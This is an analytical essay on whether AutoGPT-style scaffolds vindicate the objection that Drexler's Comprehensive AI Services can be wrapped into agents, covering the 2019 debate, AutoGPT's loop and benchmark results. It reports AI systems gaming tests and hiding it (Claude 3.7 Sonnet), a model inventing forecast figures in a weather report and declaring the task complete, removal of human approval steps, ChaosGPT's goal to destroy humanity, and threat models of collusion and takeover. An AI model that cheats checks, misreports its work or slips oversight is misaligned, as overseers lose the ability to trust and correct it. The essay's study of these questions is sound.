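# Do LLM agent scaffolds like AutoGPT vindicate the agent-wrapping objection to Comprehensive AI Services?

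## Drexler's AI services model and the objection that services can be made into agents

Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS, is a model of how AI could match and then exceed human ability without being a single mind. Eric Drexler (2019) proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that general capability would come from a growing stock of task-focused systems, including systems that build new ones. He was responding to writing that pictured advanced AI as one powerful agent with its own goals. The best-known example is Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

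Critics replied that someone would make an agent by joining a few services together and giving them a goal. This wrapping objection stayed hypothetical until 2023, when AutoGPT and similar programs began to run a language model in a loop toward whatever goal a user typed in. Drexler reassessed his services model the same year. Whether such programs vindicate the objection matters in practice. If bounded services can deliver nearly everything people want from advanced AI, developers and governments can turn down the riskiest designs and lose little. But if anyone can convert a service into a dangerous agent in an afternoon, a rule that permits only services adds very little safety.

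A service, in Drexler's sense, delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". A translation program, for example, takes in a sentence, returns a sentence and stops. An agent chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal, but agents can be bounded too. A self-driving car that takes its passenger to an address is an agent, and Drexler also counts it as a service. His target was the artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent, by which he meant a single, general, self-modifying system that pursues goals in the world. Much of the confusion about CAIS comes from conflating agents with AGI agents.

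Tool AI is an older idea in which AI only computes and reports answers, and people decide how to act on them. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. On its own, it answers a prompt and stops, which makes it look like a service. A scaffold is ordinary software that gives a language model a goal, carries out the actions the model outputs, and returns the results to the model.

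### Drexler's case against the AGI agent

The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in the 1960s that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Later writers mostly imagined one machine improving itself. Drexler accepts the idea of an explosion but argues that it doesn't require any one system to rewrite itself. If progress in AI will eventually automate any human task, it will eventually automate AI research, which consists of human tasks. The work is spread over loosely coupled jobs, such as devising training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network architectures and designing chips, and none of them requires universal competence. By 2017 researchers were already using automated search to find better network designs. An AGI agent might one day be a product of such research, but it has no natural role in running it.

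Drexler argues in one chapter heading that "AGI agents offer no compelling value". People value AI for what it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and a society with a service for developing new services can develop one for either task. An AGI agent would need the same machinery in a single closed system, where nobody could test the parts separately or use rival versions to check one another. He adds that the "C" in CAIS is effectively the "G" in AGI, so anyone who credits an AGI agent with abilities beyond CAIS has either misunderstood the model or rejected it.

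That last move is partly a matter of definition, and much of the argument depends on it. It means that a service exists or could exist for any task, but it doesn't by itself guarantee the service's speed, cost or quality, which were the points the critics pressed hardest.

The safety argument starts from two of Bostrom's theses. Instrumental convergence holds that the same subgoals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, serve a wide range of final goals. Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky's example of a machine whose only goal is to play the best possible chess, which gives it a reason to convert everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. Drexler argues from the second thesis against careless uses of the first. If intelligence and goals are independent, a very intelligent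 system can have a short-lived goal, such as translating a sentence. Seizing resources would waste such a system's effort, and developers who select for efficiency will usually remove any tendency to do so. He writes that optimised components of AI development systems will have no time to spare for thoughts of world domination.

The argument seems sound for tasks that end. Drexler also holds that essentially all practical tasks end or divide naturally into tasks that do. That claim is a prediction about what people will ask for, and it is less certain than the argument.

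Drexler thinks developers can readily prevent several very capable systems from conspiring to deceive their operators. Collusion is easiest among a small number of similar actors who deal with each other repeatedly and can observe each other's actions. Developers can instead use many systems with different training and opposed jobs, some proposing answers and others criticising them, and make each one a fixed copy with no memory of earlier rounds. Any one critic can then thwart collusion. Diverse proposers and critics also produce better answers, so developers have a commercial reason to build this way.

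Drexler expects people to give machines direct control of fast "tactical" decisions, such as those in missile defence and financial trading, because those who refuse will lose. He argues that humans can still make strategic decisions, since a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a human to choose from, quickly if necessary. American nuclear strategy, for example, was planned and revised over decades, yet it provides for an immediate counterstrike. He concludes that senior decision makers will probably keep their authority unless someone forces them out.

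### What Drexler conceded

In his introduction, Drexler promises the benefits of general-purpose AI without the dangers of self-modifying agents, provided that developers act responsibly. This encourages the common summary that CAIS avoids the risks of agents, but Drexler retracts much of that promise in the rest of the report.

Drexler's model includes agents, which he calls a class of service-providing products. He expects people to want systems that plan and act in the world, and he includes the development of stable, task-focused agents among the services on offer. He also grants that combinations of services could reproduce the behaviour of a unitary AGI system, and that comprehensive services would include building unaligned AGI agents, whose goals conflict with human ones. He sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Because so many people want to realise the dream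 of AGI, he thinks someone is likely to do so "unless actively prevented".

He describes two ways for this to go wrong. People may deliberately build adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as a money-maximiser, and he calls this a possibility "or likelihood". Services that developers have coupled together may also begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He offers no solution on the conditions for avoiding this and asks for further study.

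After these concessions, Drexler's remaining claim is mostly that services of superintelligent quality will come before AGI agents, or readily could, so that by the time anyone builds a dangerous agent, the rest of the world will have advisers and security systems of comparable quality. His safety case rests on this head start at least as much as on the harmlessness of any single service. Years later he was still correcting the stronger reading, in a post quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, where he wrote that the importance of agent-focused concerns is "assumed, not debated".

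### Karnofsky's tool AI and Gwern's reply

This dispute is often confused with an earlier one. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* gives the history, including the reply from the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky that tool AI is not trivial to build and not obviously the way AGI should or will develop.

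Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best and leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. In his account, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity. The tool then displays the result, while the agent executes it. He argued that in most or all modern software, programmers can separate the two steps and set the second to "display". He meant this to be reassuring, but a programmer who can set the second step to "display" can also set it to "execute". The best-known defence of tools therefore already implied that a tool is one small change away from an agent.

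The standard reply to Karnofsky is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern that was online by 2017. It predates Drexler's report by at least two years, so it can't originally have been a refutation of CAIS, though people sometimes cite it as one. Gwern later added the report to the essay's list of links. The essay makes two arguments, one economic and one about intelligence.

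The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about the gains from speeding up part of a process. If a fraction p of the total time goes to steps that a machine can accelerate by a factor s, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Gwern's example is a trading algorithm under human supervision. If the human accounts for half the delay, p is 0.5, and even an infinite s only doubles the firm's trading speed. A competitor with no human in the loop does not face this limit. Gwern also cites the history of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves. Later, the humans picked among the programs' suggestions, and by about 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games. People also want tasks done more than they want advice. A driver,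 for example, would rather be at the destination than have good directions to it. Gwern allows that regulation and fear of disaster may slow the change, but says the pressure will remain.

Drexler had conceded the trading case, so he and Gwern disagree only about slower decisions. The same formula shows why that disagreement is hard to settle. Suppose a project takes a hundred days, one of which is spent waiting for human approval. Removing the human makes the project about one per cent faster, which is hardly worth the risk, so Drexler looks right. But if AI compresses the other ninety-nine days into one, the wait for approval becomes half the project's length, and the pressure Gwern describes to remove the human returns. Drexler's distinction between tactics and strategy may hold for a while and then weaken as the rest of the work gets faster.

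Gwern argues that an agent, a system that can choose actions, will also learn and infer better. Such agents are trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. They can choose which parts of an input to examine, how long to compute, or which example to study next. On one toy problem, a learner that picks its own examples needs a number proportional to log(1/ε) to bring its error down to ε, while a passive learner needs a number proportional to 1/ε. For an error of one in a thousand, ignoring constants, that is roughly seven examples against a thousand. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, reached professional level by predicting human moves and became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent does at least as well as the best tool, given enough data to learn when acting helps, because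 an agent can always decline to act, in which case it is a tool.

Much of this is compatible with CAIS. Many of the "actions" on Gwern's list take place inside a computation or during training, and a translation network that chooses which words to attend to is still a service by Drexler's definition. The argument is better evidence that choosing is useful than that a useful system must pursue goals in the world.

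Gwern also doesn't argue that services are easy to wrap. The essay attributes agents' superiority to choosing and learning, and it lists greater difficulty of implementation among their drawbacks. Gwern comes closer to the wrapping objection in a later remark about GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 had learned only to predict text but could imitate agents well, which Gwern writes made the danger of planning inside a tool seem less theoretical.

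*Tools want to become agents* argues instead that if an owner asks a tool for the best plan their resources allow, that plan may well be to use the tool as an agent, because the tool is one of those resources and a uniquely effective one. The tool could therefore recommend this even if nobody wanted an agent beforehand.

### The 2019 debate

The wrapping objection appeared in the online discussion of Drexler's report in 2019. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and regular contributor to AI safety forums, asked why nobody would cobble an AGI together out of services, or hire services to design one, as soon as that became possible. If agents arrive almost together with the services, the services have little head start and the world gets no quiet period in which to prepare its defences. Dai added that if being early offers a chance to take over the world, that alone would be a compelling reason to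 build an AGI. Dai found little in Drexler's case for expecting a delay beyond the remark that AGI, unlike CAIS, requires conceptual breakthroughs. Dai then described a design that connects a service that makes plans to one that executes them, and connects both to the internet so that they can call on other services. Apart from the language model, this is close to what AutoGPT's developers built four years later.

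Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had written a long summary of the report, defended Drexler up to a point. He argued that bounded services, combined in a simple way, do not form a system that optimises over the long term. In his example, one service thinks for an hour and returns a plan, and another carries out the plan's next step. Both are bounded, so he thought the pair should not tend to gather resources. Dai asked what would stop a plan to cure cancer from including deceiving anyone who might interfere, if the builder had removed human review to save time.

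Shah conceded that he had put it wrongly. The dangerous subgoals could still arise, but "one level up", in the plan instead of in the service that wrote it. He thought this made them easier to deal with, because people can read a plan, test it against a model of human approval, or ask for a pragmatic reading of the request. He admitted that he could not say exactly why this seemed so much easier to him. He also doubted that Drexler would call Dai's system an AGI agent at all, since no training process had trained the whole system toward a single goal. Another participant said that Drexler would never consider "cure cancer" a safe assignment for software, and that people would have to break it into narrower tasks. Dai and Shah agreed in the end that this was an important crux and that the report's arguments did not settle it.

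Dai's example shows a weakness in Shah's defence. A readable plan protects people only if somebody reads it, and the builder in the example had removed that person from the process.

Shah agreed with the critics about performance. He expected that for any given task, with enough data and computing power, one integrated system would beat a modular collection of services, as had already happened in computer vision and language processing. Drexler replied by email that whatever mechanism integrates skills inside an opaque agent could equally well integrate services in the open, and that most skills, such as organic synthesis and ancient Greek, have little to do with each other. Shah later refined his view, saying that structured systems would handle the hardest tasks at any given time and integrated systems would replace them as resources grew.

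Richard Ngo wrote *Comments on CAIS* (2019) after several conversations with Drexler. He accepted that AI services would probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single superhuman AGI existed. His main objection is that the safety of powerful services is hard to ensure, while weak services are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo's most specific worry is about how services are combined. Someone has to select services for a new task, fit them together and monitor the result. An AI system that does this job will need a broad understanding of the world and training over very long stretches of activity, and such a system is hard to keep bounded. If it has goals, it can use every service under it to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build this overseer from bounded services too, in which case the question is again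 whether that arrangement could compete.

Ngo also doubted that leaders would keep control of strategy. He argued that once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI system's advice, the firm has no reason to keep them, and the consolidated system that remains may well be given an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threat models. That agreement is in some tension with Drexler's confidence that senior decision makers would stay in control.

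### Four claims inside one objection

People who say that services will turn into agents are usually making several claims at once, and Drexler had not rejected all of them.

The feasibility claim is that turning services into an agent is easy and takes few resources. Drexler granted most of it. His model included bounded agents from the start, and he said that mature services could be used to build AGI agents. He did not concede the timing, because he thought AGI agents needed breakthroughs that services did not. An agent that is easy to build from a text predictor would therefore count against his timetable only if it came close to being an AGI agent.

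According to the incentive claim, people will turn services into agents because they want agents or must compete with those who have them. Drexler accepted that people would want agents, and that competition would push them to use agents for fast tactical decisions. He denied that competition would force anyone to build AGI agents or give up control of strategy.

Drexler flatly rejected the performance claim, that the resulting agents do better than bounded services under human direction. Gwern, Ngo and Shah all expected agents or integrated systems to do better, but for different reasons, and none of them had a wrapped language model in mind. The competitive half of the incentive claim depends on the performance claim, because nobody has to match a rival whose agents do worse.

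The danger claim is that these agents bring back the risks that Drexler wanted to avoid. He accepted this claim for self-modifying agents with open-ended goals but denied it for agents with bounded tasks. He also took seriously the chance that something similar to the open-ended agents could emerge from coupled services. An agent that gathers access or resists correction during a bounded task would be evidence against him, but one that simply books a flight and stops is not, however well it does the task.

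## How AutoGPT works and what each side inferred from it

AutoGPT is a free program that lets a language model work through a task one action at a time. Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released it on 30 March 2023, according to Ivan Belcic's *What is AutoGPT?*, a guide on IBM's website. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, a language model released a few weeks earlier. In AutoGPT's documentation, the developers call the concept fairly simple: "let an LLM [large language model] decide what to do over and over", and feed the results of its actions back into the prompt.

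### The loop

The user types in a goal, and GPT-4 turns it into a name, a role and five narrower goals. In Maarten Grootendorst's example in *Decoding Auto-GPT*, the user asks for a vegan chocolate recipe and GPT-4 names the agent RecipeGPT. AutoGPT then puts all of this into a long standard prompt.

Lilian Weng (2023) reproduces that prompt in *LLM-powered Autonomous Agents*. The prompt instructs the model to make its own decisions "without seeking user assistance" and to save anything important to a file, because its short-term memory holds only about 4,000 words. It then lists twenty commands, ending with "task complete". The others include commands to search Google, open a website, delete a file, run Python code, send a tweet and start a helper agent. The model must reply in a fixed format with its thoughts, its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of its own work and one command.

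The model only produces text, so it can't carry out the command itself. The program finds the command in that text, runs the matching code and collects the result. GPT-4 retains nothing between calls, so the program also has to keep a record of what happened. Grootendorst explains that it converts each exchange into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores the list in a database. GPT-4 summarises the stored steps, and the summary goes into the next prompt. The cycle repeats until the model outputs "task complete" or the user interrupts it.

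By default, the user has to approve every AutoGPT command. Starting the program with the "--continuous" option removes that step. The developers warn in the user guide that this mode is "NOT recommended", because the program may run forever or do things the user would not have authorised. Users can limit the number of steps, and the program can only reach files in one folder unless someone changes a setting. In Karnofsky's terms, the option turns AutoGPT from a tool, which displays the action it has chosen, into an agent, which executes it.

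### A weather report in three turns

LangChain, which makes components for software built on language models, had its own version of AutoGPT running within three weeks. LangChain's *AutoGPT* page includes the full log of a run on 18 April 2023. The goal was "write a weather report for SF today", and the model had four commands: search, write a file, read a file and finish.

The program sent the first prompt at 21:31:28, with an empty memory. The model replied with a short plan and the search command, with the query "what is the current weather in san francisco". The program ran the search and got back a snippet that gave 54°F and sunny, with a "RealFeel" of 66°F.

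Eleven seconds later, the program sent the same prompt again with the model's first reply and the search result attached. The model chose the command for writing a file and supplied the text of the report, which gave the current weather as sunny and 54°F and forecast a high of 62°F, a low of 50°F and no rain. The program saved the text as weather_report.txt.

In the third turn, the prompt also contained a message that the program had written the file. The model output the finish command with the message "I have completed all my objectives", and the program stopped. The third prompt came less than half a minute after the first.

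The high, the low and the rain forecast aren't in the search result, so the model made them up. The same reply included a note under "criticism" that the report needed to be accurate. No part of the program compared the report with the search result, and the model's output alone determined that the job was done.

### How much of this is ordinary code

LangChain's published version of AutoGPT calls the model once per turn. The rest is routine code that assembles the prompt, extracts the command from the reply, looks it up in a list, runs it and adds the result to the history. If the model names a command that doesn't exist, the code adds an error message to the next prompt and continues. The loop takes fewer than a hundred lines, though it relies on LangChain's other components. Weng notes that much of AutoGPT's own code parses the format of the model's replies.

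LangChain's loop counts its turns but has no limit on them. Unless something crashes, it runs until the model outputs "finish" or a person types "q" or "stop". A person can stop it this way only if the developer has switched on human feedback, which is off by default, and even then the program asks for feedback after it has run the command. In Dai's 2019 example, a builder removed human review to save time. Here, a second developer dropped the original program's approval step within three weeks of that program's release, and apparently nobody found this remarkable.

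All this seems to prove the feasibility claim. A competent programmer with access to GPT-4 could build an agent in an afternoon, and much of its independence came from a few lines of the prompt. Weng also reproduces the prompt of GPT-Engineer, a program from the same period that writes software. That prompt instructed the model to ask the user clarifying questions before starting, and a programmer could easily swap one set of instructions for the other.

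The wrapper was cheap to build, but OpenAI had already paid to develop GPT-4, which did the planning, and the loop did not make GPT-4 any better at it. AutoGPT was general and pursued goals in the world, but it was not an AGI agent in Drexler's sense because it could only add to its notes, not change the model inside it. The only part of Drexler's case that AutoGPT could weaken was therefore his timetable.

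### What the critics concluded

Few writers have connected AutoGPT to CAIS by name. Most of the relevant views come from arguments over whether language models are tools or agents.

In one of these arguments, in 2023, a commenter on a post by the AI safety researcher Seth Herd wrote that language models show surprisingly little agency for their intelligence, and that alignment theorists had never predicted such a gap. Gwern disagreed, pointing out that someone had connected OpenAI's models to a command line and tried to make them autonomous as early as June 2020. Developers soon gave models access to the live internet. Start-ups such as Adept set out solely to turn models into agents, and OpenAI itself was adding plugins that let its models browse the web and run code. Gwern wrote that competition was driving this because agency makes models more useful, "exactly as predicted". The commenter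 replied that a model will use the tools it is given but shows no drive to change the world, since it responds to a prompt and then stops.

Gwern and the commenter both seem right, because they meant different things by agency. Gwern lists things that people did to language models, which is good evidence for the incentive claim. The commenter's point was closer to the danger claim. Gwern's prediction had also come only partly true. An earlier essay by Gwern had forecast that people would want agents, and that systems which choose their own actions and data would be more intelligent. But GPT-4 acquired most of its ability by predicting a fixed body of text. Gwern's explanation is that people wrote the text, so a model that learns to predict it learns to imitate agents.

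Herd thought AutoGPT's early failures were weak evidence, because a quick first attempt going badly was little reason to expect later attempts to fail. Later attempts did go much better. Herd also argued that if language models never made good agents, developers would try to build agents from whatever came next. This second argument is less useful as a forecast, since no failure could count against it, and Herd allowed that the near-term advantage of agency might be huge or too small to matter.

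The clearest exchange about AutoGPT and CAIS is in the comments on Matthew Barnett's *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023). Barnett still agreed with much of Drexler's report but thought it neglected foundation models, large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. He described GPT-4 as "just a bounded service, which is exactly what Drexler was talking about". A critic answered that dangerous AI would probably come from larger language models in "Auto-GPT-like setups" that also keep learning as they work. The critic thought such a system's goals might start out in the prompt, where a user can see and change them, but expected them to move increasingly into the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, partly because companies were already training models to have particular values.

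This objection is more precise than any made in 2019. AutoGPT supplied only the setup, without the larger model or the continual learning.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went further. He argued that an AI system can't begin to succeed at long tasks without also behaving more as if it wanted things, or at least that it would be extremely surprising if one did. One respondent expected most agency to come from scaffolds that prompt for it rather than from the model. The disagreement matters because a developer can delete a scaffold, but if Soares is right, the model itself becomes more like an agent as it improves, whether or not anyone puts it in a scaffold.

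Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed this view in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training and can't make them docile just by wanting them to be. As training makes the systems more effective, it also tends to make them more driven. For example, Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers instead of solving the problem, and some users reported that it hid this from them. Neither Anthropic nor the users wanted the model to cheat, but its training had rewarded cheating that worked. Yudkowsky and Soares add that AI companies are trying to build agents anyway, because customers want them and investors are excited about them.

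If they are right, the troublesome tendencies would already be in the model rather than in the loop, and a world of unwrapped services would have them too. That would be worse for CAIS than the wrapping objection, which assumes that the services are harmless until someone joins them together. However, in the Claude example the model did a bounded task badly by cheating on a test, which doesn't show that it had any goal beyond passing.

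### Drexler's reassessment and Barak's reply

Drexler reviewed his report in 2023 and judged that its abstract model fitted the new reality quite well, though he admitted that the technology had diverged far from anything he anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but one language model could now translate, summarise and write code. His new principle was that general capabilities can support focused roles, since users mostly gave GPT-4 one limited job at a time.

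Drexler qualified his old argument that AGI agents offer no compelling value, conceding that general agentic systems "may be more directly accessible than previously thought" and that people would probably build them. In Section 13 of the report, he had argued that AGI agents are more complex than services because they have to combine many unlike abilities in one system. Language models had already combined many of these abilities, and he accepted that this undercut his argument "significantly (but not decisively)". He also found the new evidence "far from reassuring" on safety. A model that can imitate many kinds of people can also play the part of an AI system that plans world conquest, and he wrote that by playing this part it can become such a system.

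Drexler's concession on access weakens his timetable. If the same model supplies both services and agents, services have a shorter head start, as Dai had suspected. But Drexler kept his claim about value, writing that he knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unitary agent would be more useful or safer than a group of task-focused ones. He expected the main threat to come from people who misuse AI.

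Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, replied to Gwern with a point about where the intelligence comes from. He did not deny that agents are useful or that people will build them. He described a chatbot such as GPT-3.5 as an "intelligence forklift" with a light adapter attached. The forklift is the model that learned to predict static text, and he said this learning used 99.9 per cent of the training computation. Reinforcement learning and other adjustments used the rest.

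AutoGPT fits this description very well, since its wrapper involved no training. The 99.9 per cent figure applies to an older generation of models, though, and developers have since put far more computation into reinforcement learning. Barak's argument also bears more on performance than on danger. Even if the model does all of the work, in AutoGPT's continuous mode a loop with a goal in it determines what that work is directed towards.

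### Whether readable plans make agents safer

Some people found AutoGPT's design encouraging. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, argued in 2023 that agents which plan in ordinary language are safer than a single opaque system of similar ability, because an overseer can read their goals and plans and stop a bad step before the agent takes it. On this view, agency that comes from a scaffold is much better news than agency from further training of the model. Shah defended Drexler with a similar argument in 2019, that dangerous subgoals would show up in a plan people can inspect.

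LangChain's log supports this up to a point. Anyone can read the three turns in a few minutes and see what the program did. But a reader who checked only the plan would have approved the run, because the plan was harmless and the self-criticism included a reminder to be accurate. A reader could find the invented temperatures only by comparing the report with the search result. The "reasoning" in each reply is also just more text from the model, and the program cannot check whether it explains the command beside it.

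Soares raised a deeper objection in a reply to Drexler. He expected that if a powerful system were divided into services, either the services would leave out the core of intelligence and be irrelevant, or one of them would contain enough general intelligence to bring back the whole problem of controlling it. In AutoGPT, that component would be GPT-4, which produces all the readable plans but whose own workings nobody can read in the same way.

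Drexler's answer is to stop relying on any single component. His *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026) describes "agency architectures" modelled on human institutions. Competing models draft plans, other models look for flaws, and people choose between the results with AI advice. Specialised systems then carry out the chosen plan in bounded pieces with fixed budgets, while monitors report problems. Drexler made a similar case in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a January 2025 essay in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*.

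AutoGPT has almost none of this structure. One model writes the plan, criticises it, picks the command and marks the work as finished. Its prompt allows it to start helper agents, but these are further copies of OpenAI's models that follow the main model's instructions. Barnett's critic made a related point about the whole industry, that Drexler had pictured a modular world but by 2023 there were "three big labs with three big foundation models". Copies of one model have the same training and largely the same values, so they are poor checks on each other. Barnett accepted that this counted significantly against Drexler, though he thought different prompts and pressure to specialise could still produce variety.

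### Whether AutoGPT is itself a service

A defender of CAIS can also claim AutoGPT as an example of it. The weather run used three calls to a language model and one web search, and left one small file, so it easily meets Drexler's definition of a service.

But the weather task set those bounds, and the program would have accepted almost any other goal. Within two weeks of AutoGPT's release, someone had used it to create ChaosGPT, with instructions to destroy humanity and attain immortality. It reportedly looked up nuclear weapons and posted some rude tweets. ChaosGPT was harmless because it was incompetent, but its goal was as open-ended as anything Drexler had warned about. The same code could be a service or an attempt at a rogue agent, depending on the goal a user gave it. Drexler was right that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, but that gives a regulator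 very little help in telling them apart.

This defence may make CAIS impossible to refute, because if every agent with a task counts as a service, no number of agents can be evidence against the model. Recent praise for Drexler shows how loose the description has become. In *Import AI 441*, an issue of his newsletter headlined "My agents are working. Are yours?", Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) credited Drexler with seeing, before ChatGPT, that powerful AI would first arrive as a collection of interacting services rather than as an inscrutable independent agent. Drexler himself wrote in 2026 that "agentic" workflows organise task-focused behaviour and do not amount to autonomous pursuit of goals. A critic could argue that these same workflows are the agents Gwern predicted.

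CAIS probably can't be wrong as a vocabulary, but Drexler also made predictions that can be, and he downgraded some of them himself in 2023. Others are harder to judge. The respondent who disagreed with Soares gave a 70 per cent chance that by 1 December 2025 AI could write novels that blinded readers or AI judges would prefer at least half the time to a random one from an American bookshop. If that happened, he gave an 85 per cent chance that a system about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Another participant objected that nobody knew how to measure "tool-like", and that this was nearly the whole disagreement.

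Drexler's answers to the performance and danger claims avoid that problem because they concern results and behaviour. In the 2026 essay he still maintains that bounded tasks don't lead to self-preservation or the pursuit of resources. He accepts that cheating on objectives and deception remain real risks, but regards them as problems for engineers and governments to solve, not as consequences of capability itself.

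## What tests show about the wrapper and the model inside it

AutoGPT did badly in the first careful tests. In *GAIA*, Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) tried it on 466 questions that are simple but tedious for people. One co-author worked at AutoGPT. A typical easy question asks how many patients enrolled in a certain clinical trial, according to a US government website. Level 1 questions generally take up to five steps, Level 2 questions five to ten, and Level 3 questions any number. Each question has one short correct answer.

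| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Minutes per Level 1 question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.19 |
| AutoGPT running GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 |
| GPT-4 with plugins chosen by a person | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 0.65 |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 6.8 |

On the easiest questions, the loop added about five points to GPT-4's score and took forty times as long. On Level 2, it did worse than GPT-4 alone, answering about one question in 245 correctly. GPT-4 did best when a person chose its plugins, such as a web browser or a calculator, for each question. Mialon and colleagues concluded that a person working with GPT-4 and plugins gave the best score for the time spent.

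This is close to the comparison needed for Drexler's case, and the services under human direction scored higher. But the testers picked the plugins by guessing what each question required, so the researchers treat that score as an "oracle" estimate of what GPT-4 could do with better automatic selection. Once it had the plugins, GPT-4 also refined its own searches and backtracked, so it was already acting a little like an agent. The researchers suspected that AutoGPT's prompts and settings explained some of its poor result.

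Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, tested several models in the same AutoGPT-style loop. In one test, the agent had to buy the item that matched a description from a simulated shop with over a million real Amazon products. GPT-4 succeeded on 24 per cent of 50 requests, against 22.7 per cent for a small system trained to imitate demonstrations of the task, a difference of less than one purchase. GPT-4 had a larger lead in 134 text-based household games, at 48.5 per cent to 30.6. GPT-3.5 succeeded 12 per cent of the time in the shop and an early version of Anthropic's Claude 14 per cent, and both succeeded in about 8 per cent of the games. Vicuna, a free model, scored zero on both tests, and in the shop it could not produce replies in the format that the loop required.

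The feasibility claim therefore holds only for sufficiently good models. Anyone could write the loop, but it did not turn Vicuna into a useful agent.

Yang and colleagues also showed GPT-4 the small system's five best suggestions before each decision in the shop. GPT-4's success rate rose from 24 to 32 per cent, higher than either had achieved alone. This modestly supports Drexler's view that specialised services can improve a general one. However, a suggestion from the small system made GPT-3.5 worse at the household games.

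### Why long tasks failed

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, it completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. At 95 per cent reliability per step, it completes a 20-step task about 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent, it does so about 82 per cent of the time. The agent has an even chance of completing a task of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is about 14 steps at 95 per cent reliability, 69 at 99 per cent and 693 at 99.9 per cent. A gain in reliability too small to notice in a single reply can therefore determine whether an agent is useful.

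The GAIA scores roughly fit this. If Level 1 questions took five steps each, a score of 14.4 per cent would imply that AutoGPT got about 68 per cent of steps right. At that rate, it would get ten steps in a row right about 2 per cent of the time, and its Level 2 score was lower than that.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs one, but real agents do repair errors. If an agent with 95 per cent reliability on each step caught and fixed half of its mistakes, it would finish 60 per cent of 20-step tasks instead of 36 per cent.

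Errors aren't independent either. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, runs each task six times. Its paper *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every run were a coin toss, the model would succeed all six times on only one task in 64. Many failures therefore probably come from something the model can't do at all, and a scaffold that only lets it try again won't fix those.

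### One model in several scaffolds

A better scaffold might still have made up for a weak model. In February 2026, METR (2026) tested whether models performed better in two commercial coding programs, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, than in METR's own general-purpose scaffolds. METR's simplest scaffold, ReAct, is a plain loop like AutoGPT's. In its more complicated one, Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before every action, several copies propose actions, and several more rate the proposals.

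METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in both Triframe and Codex. The commercial programs, Claude Code and Codex, had no significant advantage, although their makers had optimised them for these families of models. When METR resampled its results many times to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 per cent. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as much text to work with in Claude Code barely changed its result.

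Other comparisons mostly agree. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 50.3 per cent on GAIA with one newer scaffold and 49.7 per cent with another. AutoGPT's 2023 scores average about 5 per cent over all the questions, while the best 2025 entry, Claude Opus 4, scored 64.8 per cent on the 165 public ones. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, pass rates for the same model differed by at most eight percentage points between scaffolds, but the amount of text processed per solved task differed by up to a factor of forty. Each scaffold also had its own typical way of failing, such as idling or running out of turns, whichever model it used. The choice of scaffold can therefore matter a great deal to people who pay for or supervise an agent, even if it hardly changes the score.

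One exception is CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published scientific results from the original code and data. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on it nearly doubled when the testers replaced their own scaffold with Claude Code. A badly matched scaffold can evidently keep a model from using much of its ability.

### One scaffold with several models

SWE-bench tests how well AI systems fix real bugs in published software. Its developers wrote mini-SWE-agent to compare models without elaborate scaffolds. The main part of the program is fewer than a hundred lines long. It gives the model a command line as its only tool and adds each result to a growing record. The developers say they don't tune it for higher scores.

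SWE-bench (2025) reported that this loop solved 33 of a sample of 50 tasks with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, 32 with GPT-5, 29 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 with GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model. Changing only the model could thus double the score.

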